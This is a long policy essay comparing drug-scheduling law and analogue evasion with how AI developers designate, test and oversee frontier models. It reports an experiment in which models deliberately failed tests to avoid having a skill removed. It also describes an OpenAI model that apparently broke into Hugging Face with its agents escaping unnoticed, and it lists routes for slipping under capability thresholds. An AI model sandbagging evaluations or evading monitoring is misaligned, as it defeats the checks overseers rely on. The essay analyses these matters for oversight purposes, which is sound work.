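Developers may never confirm or reverse most precautionary designations, because they replace their models so quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Its safety staff then had a more capable model to assess, and little reason to spend weeks finding out whether the older one had needed its safeguards. If the new model clearly crosses the threshold, the same protections are necessary anyway, but that doesn't show whether the old model had crossed it.

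The DEA's finding about benzylfentanyl would still be useful if the compound reappeared decades later, but a finding about Opus 4 would have little direct use once customers had moved to its successors.

A developer that keeps the weights of its old models could still check its judgement by retesting them with better methods and comparing the results with what it believed at the time. After doing this for several models, it would know whether "cannot rule out" usually meant that the danger was likely or remote. It would have to test the models without their safeguards, as it did before release. Even the large laboratory trial of 2025 was inconclusive, so a serious attempt might still leave the question open for some models.

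## How classification is evaded: analogues and near-threshold models

A manufacturer can get around a ban on a named molecule by selling an analogue, a slightly altered version that keeps the effect but isn't on any schedule. The agency then has to start again with a drug it knows less about.

When DEA announced in December 2017 that it would ban fentanyl's chemical relatives as a group, it had already issued six temporary orders since 2015, covering nine of them. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2017), underground manufacturers abroad responded to the orders by making new variants, which American traffickers sold as "noncontrolled". Deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone doubled from 9,945 in the year to January 2016 to 20,145 in the following year. These figures include deaths from fentanyl itself, so they don't show how much harm the new variants did.

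### Synthetic cannabinoids in British death records

British death records give a better measure of substitution. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* counts the deaths linked to each synthetic cannabinoid and groups the drugs by the year China, a major source, controlled them. The table below totals these deaths by group. A death linked to two of the drugs counts twice.

| Drugs | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
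|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled in China in 2015 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Controlled in China in 2018 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Controlled in China in 2021 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Other or unspecified | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **All synthetic cannabinoids** | **87** | **63** | **89** | **112** | **14** |
| Cannabis, for comparison | 370 | 463 | 518 | 511 | 512 |

China's 2018 controls named individual drugs. The count for those drugs fell from 54 to 5 within a year, while the count for drugs China had not yet controlled rose from 5 to 50. By 2020 the total was slightly higher than in 2018, so other drugs had fully made up for the decline in the banned ones.

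In 2021 China controlled synthetic cannabinoids as a class, and British detections of them then fell by almost 90 per cent. Incomplete records probably don't explain the fall, because the figure for cannabis barely changed. Producers could still avoid the controls with ADB-INACA, which lacks one part of the usual structure and so falls outside the generic definitions in both China and the UK, but it accounted for only one of the 14 detections in 2022.

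The class ban is a plausible cause of the fall, but one year of data from one country isn't enough to confirm it. Laboratories take time to recognise a new compound, so they may have missed some replacements. Users may also have moved to other kinds of drug, which the table leaves out.

Controlling a drug can also help a rival that is already on sale. *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic* reports that seizures of MDMB-4en-PINACA rose in 2020, after two similar cannabinoids came under international control. Sellers had offered it since 2017, and it was already linked to 11 British deaths in 2019, so the controls did not start its spread, though they may have sped it up.

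In November 2016, Germany passed a class-wide law covering the main families of synthetic cannabinoids. Cannabinoids with a different chemical core reached the market about two weeks later, according to *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany*. Makers had probably prepared them while the law was going through parliament. The DEA banned one of them, CUMYL-PEGACLONE, in 2023, partly because of deaths in Germany. Still, positive cases in the Munich post-mortems clearly fell after 2016, even though the laboratory was testing for these drugs more often. A class ban can therefore be useful even if makers get around it within weeks.

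### Nitazenes and the fentanyl bans

Nitazenes are opioids that the Swiss company CIBA developed as painkillers in the 1950s and never brought to market. They are not chemically related to fentanyl, so a ban on fentanyl's relatives does not cover them. The United States imposed such a ban in February 2018 and China in 2019. Nitazenes have since become the most common synthetic opioids outside the fentanyl family.

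Researchers disagree about how firmly to connect these events. *In vitro structure–activity relationships and forensic case series* describes new opioids as emerging "in response to" the two bans. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene*, from 2026, also treats the restrictions as the cause. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, from the same year, uses the weaker phrase "associated with". All three papers make the claim as background to a study of something else, so the repetition adds little evidence.

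The timing fits the American ban better than the Chinese one. *Nitazenes* reports that isotonitazene was first widely identified on the recreational market in 2019, in Europe, Canada and the United States. If makers were responding to China's ban, they had only months to choose, produce and ship a replacement, unless they saw the ban coming. Nitazenes had also appeared before either ban, including in Moscow in 1998, where ten people died.

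*Old Drugs and New Challenges* suggests that as regulators scheduled more fentanyl analogues, underground chemists searched old pharmacology papers for other opioids. The bans therefore probably affected which opioids the chemists made. The evidence that the bans increased the total supply of other opioids is much weaker. Showing that would require comparing markets the bans affected with similar markets they didn't.

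### Laws that cover the next drug

The United States tried to solve the problem in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. The act lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require a substantially similar or stronger effect, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one.

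Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, so a jury may have to choose between expert witnesses, and another jury can reach a different answer about the same drug. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the definition of an analogue too vague to apply to alpha-ethyltryptamine, a stimulant on which the experts disagreed. The DEA placed the drug under temporary control the following year.

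Prosecutors must also prove what the seller knew. *McFadden v. United States* (2015) involved a man who sold stimulants as "bath salts". The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was and what made it an analogue, even if he didn't know that the law covered it. A seller who avoids learning what is in the packet is therefore harder to convict, although a jury can infer knowledge from evidence such as concealment.

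DEA acknowledged in 2017 that selling the new fentanyl variants was already illegal under the 1986 act, but noted that these cases required additional proof. Its class-wide order of February 2018 removed that requirement. DEA's proposed definition covered any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to specified parts of the molecule, unless it was already scheduled or was approved or exempt under medicines law. A prosecutor would need to show that the substance fitted this definition, but not that it had any effect.

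DEA argued that these kinds of change had produced drugs that act like fentanyl, so every member of the class could reasonably be expected to do the same. Although that is a sensible prediction about a typical member, it is a weak basis for punishing someone over an unusual one. Two of the eight fentanyl relatives that DEA banned in 1985 turned out to be essentially inactive, and later tests found that some members of the 2018 class had little or no opioid activity.

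A broad structural ban on nitazenes could likewise cover potential medicines along with deadly drugs. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* presents a new nitazene as a possible treatment for pain and opioid addiction, and reports that potency within the family ranges from about that of morphine to 1,000 times as much. A narrower definition would spare more harmless or useful compounds but leave more room for evasion.

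Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the drugs it covers almost entirely by their effect rather than their chemistry. It bans the supply of anything that can affect a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and some other products. A seller therefore can't evade the ban by changing the molecule if the drug still has this effect. The maximum sentence for supply is seven years, half the maximum under a temporary class drug order.

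*Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* found that deaths involving synthetic cannabinoids and sedatives rose after the act came into force, while those involving stimulants fell. One cannabinoid, 5F-MDMB-PINACA (also known as 5F-ADB), rose from 1.0 per cent of detections before the act to 22.6 per cent after it, then almost disappeared from British death records after China controlled it in 2018. Controlling this drug at its source probably did more than the broad ban on domestic sales, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

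### Counterparts in AI

A developer could in principle avoid a precautionary designation by doing something similar to making an analogue. The table lists the main ways to do this, along with some ways a dangerous model could escape classification without anyone intending it. "Observed" means that the practice exists, not that a developer used it to evade a rule.

| Route | Status | Nearest drug counterpart |
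|---|---|---|
| Releasing a smaller or distilled version just below the threshold | Hypothetical as evasion | An analogue |
| Classifying a product and not the model beneath it | Observed | A limit on concentrated products but not on the plant |
| Staying under a compute threshold | Hypothetical | A product just under a concentration limit |
| Weak testing | Observed; rushed testing alleged | Laboratories that don't yet test for a new drug |
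| A model that underperforms when tested | Observed in staged experiments; hypothetical in a real designation | None |
| Open-weight models that follow months later | Observed for general ability | Another manufacturer supplying a substitute |

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the original model was below the High capability threshold, a distilled version ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to think its capability has increased significantly. This exemption doesn't cover distilled versions of a High model. A developer could still tune such a version to score just below the threshold, but if it were actually less capable, releasing it with lighter safeguards would comply with the rule. It would be evasion only if the tests missed an ability that the distilled model had kept.

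Claude Sonnet 4 shows how hard it would be to tell a model deliberately held below a threshold from one that simply fell short. Anthropic left it under ASL-2 despite some inconclusive scores, and nothing suggests that the company held it back to keep it there. For models just short of a threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

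OpenAI's framework applies to deployments, so a designation can cover a whole product. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, including its tools, as High in biology, which makes sense because a model is more dangerous when it can browse the web and run code. A change to the deployment, such as releasing the weights, also requires a new assessment. With Astra, OpenAI designated the model itself and restricted only its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), so the classification still applied to the public version.

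Focusing on products is riskier when a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist said the monitoring was not running because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The framework allowed OpenAI to assess models during development if it foresaw a severe risk, but that depended on the same forecasts of capability.

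Compute thresholds classify a model by the amount of calculation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could try to stay just below the threshold by training more efficiently. OpenAI has noted that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models even if nobody tries to evade it. Anthropic's measure of effective compute reduces this problem by also counting improvements in training methods.

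Weak tests can let a model avoid classification without any change to the model. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would probably remain below the threshold even with six times the effective compute. The company later disclosed that its early tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and it dropped the sixfold figure because it could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

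The evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests is less direct. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that spring, also accuses OpenAI of rushing tests to avoid delaying releases. Its technical criticism of the framework is stronger. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper bound to clear a model. That requires adding a margin for abilities the tests failed to bring out, which the framework does not specify.

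A model might also deliberately do worse on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported in 2024 that several leading models deliberately failed arithmetic questions after reading that high scores would lead developers to remove the skill. Apollo designed the experiment to see whether this could happen, so the result doesn't show that any model has avoided a designation this way. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative estimate of the model's true ability. Drug agencies don't face this problem, because a molecule's properties don't change when it is being tested.

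Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest parallel to substitute drugs. They have tended to match the leading closed models after some months. A designation by Anthropic or OpenAI does not bind the companies that make open-weight models, and a user can choose one of these models to avoid another developer's safeguards. An open-weight developer would also struggle to meet ASL-3. Anthropic noted that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the required tests against misuse, because people can probably remove its safeguards with further training.

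### Changing the standard

A drug maker can change the molecule but not the schedule. An AI developer that wrote its own policy can change the policy.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the part of its security standard that covers employees who might steal the model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The new version excluded every insider working for a state and any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised to guard against other employees, who have no persistent access and can't request temporary access.

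Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. The danger from weapons help at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft was. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, the main concern was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not depend on theft.

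The argument about weapons is plausible, but it has gaps. A single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. Outside hackers, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. How much the exclusion matters also depends on how many employees can request access, which the policy doesn't specify. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier wording. Even if the change was right, people have less reason to trust a standard that a developer narrows just before applying it for the first time.

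Obsolete identified another commitment that had changed before Opus 4 came out. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning. The 2025 policy described the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards than ASL-3 but did not include those tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for changes. It had explained in its changelog in March that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. That is a reasonable objection to the original design, but Opus 4 was the first release the old promise would have covered.

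OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

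As with drug substitution, a restriction prevents less harm if people can easily get the same thing elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, there was a 30 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, and if it was, safeguards costing $20 million would avert $300 million of harm a year. Suppose that a rival then releases an unguarded model, and 80 per cent of that harm would happen even with the safeguards. The avertable harm falls to $60 million and the expected benefit to $18 million, which is less than the $20 million the safeguards cost.

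The calculation assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, but developers respond to one another. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the less careful company but set no fixed minimum, so if that company relaxed its safeguards further, OpenAI could follow. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more favourable. Its author did not trust OpenAI to remain the more protective company, but thought a promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than none. Anthropic's 2026 commitment to keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons is firmer because, as Williams and Freund explain, it applies whatever competitors do.

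A developer can also make its standard stricter. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was already requiring new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which took about 20 per cent more computing. But OpenAI had stated in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, and it designated Astra under the existing version.

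### Why developers have less need to evade

Drug makers create analogues to get around rules that someone else enforces. AI developers designate their own models voluntarily, apart from whatever Californian and EU law now require of OpenAI and others (OpenAI, 2026). A developer that doesn't want a designation can usually decide against one, so it has little reason to build a model that falls just below its own threshold. Evasion would become more attractive if a government set the threshold or if a designation had serious consequences for the developer.

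A drug maker has to keep the effect that led to the ban, because customers want that effect. Few of an AI company's customers want help with biological weapons, so a developer can remove that ability and lose little business. If it succeeds, the result is a safer product rather than an analogue. Cybersecurity is closer to the drug case, because customers will pay for a model that can find and fix software flaws, and the same skills help attackers.

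Motives are harder to judge for AI developers than for drug makers. When a new fentanyl variant appears soon after a ban and has no other use, its maker's purpose is fairly clear. A model that scores just below a threshold might be the result of deliberate design, poor testing or chance, and regulators can't tell which from the score alone.

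## Who decides, and who can object

The DEA can make selling a new substance a federal crime by publishing a temporary order, and the statute bars anyone from asking a court to review that order directly. AI developers classify their own models with even less outside supervision, although some of their promises have had legal force in California since January 2026.

### The tests a temporary order must meet

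In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court read the Controlled Substances Act as requiring the Attorney General to make two kinds of findings before temporarily scheduling a drug. After considering the three factors on abuse and public health, he must find that temporary scheduling is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard. He must also make the usual Schedule I findings on potential for abuse, medical use and safety.

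The second test comes from a general section of the act that forbids placing a drug in any schedule without the findings required for that schedule. The government conceded that this section applied. DEA's August 2026 order on the kratom relatives does not fit easily with that reading, because DEA noted in the order that it could act without examining medical use. Whether DEA must examine medical use rarely matters for a new street drug, which almost never has one. It would matter for a drug that some doctors already favoured, and DEA used its emergency power on such a drug within a year of getting that power.

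### MDMA and the missing delegation

On 31 May 1985 DEA announced that it would place MDMA, the drug sold as Ecstasy, in Schedule I from 1 July. The statute requires a 30-day wait between the notice of intent and the order, but DEA put both in the same document. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Caudle* (1987) that the order was therefore ineffective. Sellers still had a month's warning, but the wait also gives the health department time to comment, and according to the Tenth Circuit's *U.S. v. Spain* (1987), the department took no part in the MDMA decision.

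While the emergency order was in force, an administrative law judge held hearings on permanent control. He concluded that MDMA had an accepted medical use and recommended the less restrictive Schedule III. DEA's lawyers contested his opinion in the *Government's Exceptions to the Opinion and Recommended Ruling*, and in November 1986 the DEA Administrator rejected it and placed MDMA in Schedule I permanently. In 1987, an appeals court threw out that rule as well, in *Grinspoon v. DEA*, because the Administrator had misinterpreted the scheduling criteria. DEA placed MDMA in Schedule I again in February 1988.

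Defendants also argued that DEA had no authority to issue the emergency order. The Attorney General had delegated his functions under the 1970 drug law to DEA in 1973, but Congress did not create the emergency power until 1984, and he had not delegated it separately. The Tenth Circuit held that the old delegation did not cover the new power. It reasoned that judging a threat to public safety was a task for the Attorney General and his immediate staff, not for a "technical group" like DEA. The court also pointed out that a temporary listing could bring lasting penalties, since the defendant had received a two-year prison sentence.

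The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Emerson* (1988) followed this reasoning and reversed the convictions of three men who had pleaded guilty to MDMA offences. The majority thought the emergency procedure left the Attorney General "almost unfettered discretion", so he had to delegate that power to DEA explicitly. One judge dissented, arguing that DEA already weighed the same three factors in ordinary scheduling and that the men had clear notice that selling MDMA was illegal.

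The dissent was right about notice, but the majority's rule was easy to follow. The Attorney General had already rewritten the delegation in July 1987 to cover later amendments to the drug law. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court Overturns Drug Case Convictions* reported that the ruling would have limited effect because the Justice Department had moved to clarify DEA's role. The defendants won because of who had issued the emergency order and when. None of these decisions on the order tested DEA's judgement that MDMA was an imminent hazard.

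### What the Supreme Court left open to a defendant

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant called Euphoria in a home laboratory while it was under a temporary scheduling order. They received sentences of 42 and 27 months (*United States v. Touby*, 3d Cir. 1990). They argued before the Supreme Court that Congress had handed over the power to define crimes with too little guidance. The justices unanimously held that the required findings, factors and notice were enough, even if Congress must give more guidance for criminal law than for other regulation.

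The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General could both ban a drug and prosecute the people who made it. They did not object to ordinary scheduling, where HHS has a veto. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the separation of powers concerns the three branches of government, not the division of work within one, and that whether another official should hold the power was a policy question for Congress. The Court also confirmed that the Attorney General could delegate temporary scheduling to DEA.

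The Court held that the ban on judicial review of temporary orders only delays review, because anyone harmed by a permanent order can challenge it in court. A person facing charges can also contest the temporary order as a defence. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that allowing this defence was essential to his vote and required by the Constitution.

The Court described a postponement of up to 18 months, but under the limits Congress set in 2012 it can last three years. The defence also helps only people the government has already charged. A chemist who obeys a mistaken order and abandons her project has to wait for a permanent rule or break the law before she can object in court.

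Even defendants may find it hard to contest the science. In *United States v. Kelly* (2017), a Las Vegas dealer had sold a powder that turned out to be ethylone. DEA's order named a related stimulant, butylone, and covered ethylone only as one of its isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. DEA's letter to HHS had not mentioned isomers. Kelly wanted an expert to testify that an isomer can have different effects, but the trial court refused to hold a hearing. The Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal and left his 70-month sentence in place.

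The appeals court relied partly on *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024, so a defendant like Kelly might now do better on the legal question, though not necessarily on the pharmacology.

Britain's main check comes before the order is made, when the Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs or have received its recommendation. The council only advises, but its involvement can protect people who obey the law, which a defence at trial can't do.

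### Who decides inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI developer tests its model, decides which category the model belongs in, and writes the rules for each category. This combines more roles than the arrangement the Toubys complained about, and the developer's commercial interest favours too little restriction rather than too much.

Executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

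In August 2026 there was a public dispute over who assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts largely agree on how the work was divided but differ on whether a team still exists, which matters because a model's risks can cut across subjects. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge, so outsiders had not known whom to hold responsible.

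### The allegation against GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer can choose most of the rules in its framework, but breaking them can be illegal. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law.

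Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, to guard against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

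OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

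Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified its rule before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI used two burdens of proof for the same model. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High. For long-range autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test, but it treated the absence of a demonstrated ability as a reason to leave safeguards out. A company may have good grounds for treating two risks differently, but outsiders are entitled to be suspicious when it interprets an unclear rule at the moment of release in a way that saves it work.

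The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code. It kept the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go further than the law requires, as the foundation of its approach. Having two documents might narrow what California can enforce if a court decides that SB 53 covers only the newer one.

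### Other legal routes

In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. A nuisance claim concerns the danger a company creates for the public, so the state doesn't have to show that the company misapplied its own categories.

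New York's governor signed a similar transparency law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can use it against a developer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office reports on their riskiest models, and the code generally calls for outside evaluators to test those models. The act allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines from August 2026. On paper, this is the strongest outside check of the three, because a regulator can examine the model instead of relying on what its developer discloses.

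### A government test of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models but does not regulate them. On 1 December 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that Astra and its successor broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

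This partly fills a gap in OpenAI's published evidence, which mostly covered attacks on individual pieces of software. An attack on a whole network is closer to the second route in OpenAI's definition of Critical. But the test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The tests also ran with the models' safeguards off, so they measured Astra's capabilities rather than what a customer can get it to do.

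The report came three months after OpenAI had classified and released the model. The institute could have published any disagreement, but it had no power to change the rating. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has likewise tested models under voluntary agreements. It is also easier to agree with a company that has already chosen its highest category. METR's review of Anthropic was harder because METR found it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold it had not yet declared crossing.

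### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The company named the first four on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly act against what OpenAI intends, and will check whether the company would notice.
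- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

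OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is a sensible place to begin after the Hugging Face attack. But none of these assignments is to decide whether a model has High or Critical capability in biology or cybersecurity, so the company still makes that decision.

The visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended in September that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns.

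Critics focused on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

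The terms on publication are better than the terms on access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing, but not what it was.

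OpenAI also has some influence over what outsiders look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this so that attackers can't use a flaw before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find a classification mistake, because the public may want to know about it at once.

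### Speed against self-interest

A developer can act quickly on its own judgement. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, while DEA took more than eight months to control the kratom relatives. The developer also has the unreleased model, its training records and the engineers who built it. A regulator starting from nothing would need months to learn what the developer's staff already know, and by then the developer might have a newer model.

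People with access to the evidence may not look at it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That July, Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's published definition of Critical. They had no way to make OpenAI answer, and with only the framework and public reports to go on, they could have been wrong about the model. But they could apply the definition to the incident as soon as it became public.

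The conflict of interest makes some decisions more suspect than others. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it accepted costs and delays, so outsiders have some reason to believe the rating, even if it was also good publicity for a powerful product. When OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need a set of safeguards, it spared itself the work. An outside reviewer with little time should therefore start with the decisions not to restrict. These are also the hardest to find, because a developer announces a precaution but may never mention one it considered and rejected.

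## What rules for AI thresholds could borrow from drug control

Drug agencies and AI developers both classify changing products on incomplete evidence, when delay may do serious harm, but AI products change faster. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and within eleven weeks had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), each covering new or updated models. DEA took more than eight months to review the kratom relatives. If an AI review took that long, the model would be several releases old by the time it was classified.

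### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model can change while keeping its name. In August 2026, the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were both in use. OpenAI distinguished them by month of release and classified the August version separately. A model's classification therefore has to name a version, and someone has to decide how to classify the next one.

Drug orders usually follow observed use and deaths, whereas OpenAI restricted Astra without any known harm from it. An AI rule has to rely mainly on tests, and if it works, there will be no fall in deaths to prove it. This difference may be shrinking. Axios reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during testing. Such incidents could become evidence for AI rules, as poisonings and drug seizures are for DEA orders.

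A late drug ban can still reduce supply, because users consume the drug and somebody has to make more. Nobody can recall model weights once a developer has published them, and each copy can be run indefinitely, so a provisional rule for open-weight models has to apply before release to be much use. Astra is easier to control because OpenAI keeps the weights and can add safeguards later.

Unlike DEA, a developer sells what it classifies. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework" under its 2026 policy. Because of this conflict of interest, a developer shouldn't simply copy the drug timetable, under which restrictions end if nobody acts.

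### A treaty rule for insufficient evidence

International trade law already has a rule for provisional measures, which governments have contested in several disputes. It is Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which took effect in 1995. Article 2.2 allows health measures "only to the extent necessary" and bars countries from maintaining them without sufficient scientific evidence, except as Article 5.7 permits.

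Under Article 5.7, a country may act when the relevant evidence is insufficient, as long as it meets four conditions:

1. the scientific evidence really is insufficient;
2. the country acts on the pertinent information it has;
3. it seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk;
4. it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has held that a country must meet all four conditions in Article 5.7. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, covers them separately in its training course on the agreement. The legal scholar Andrew Lang follows the Appellate Body in calling the provision an exemption. A country that neglects its duties under the article can't use it to avoid the ordinary requirement for evidence.

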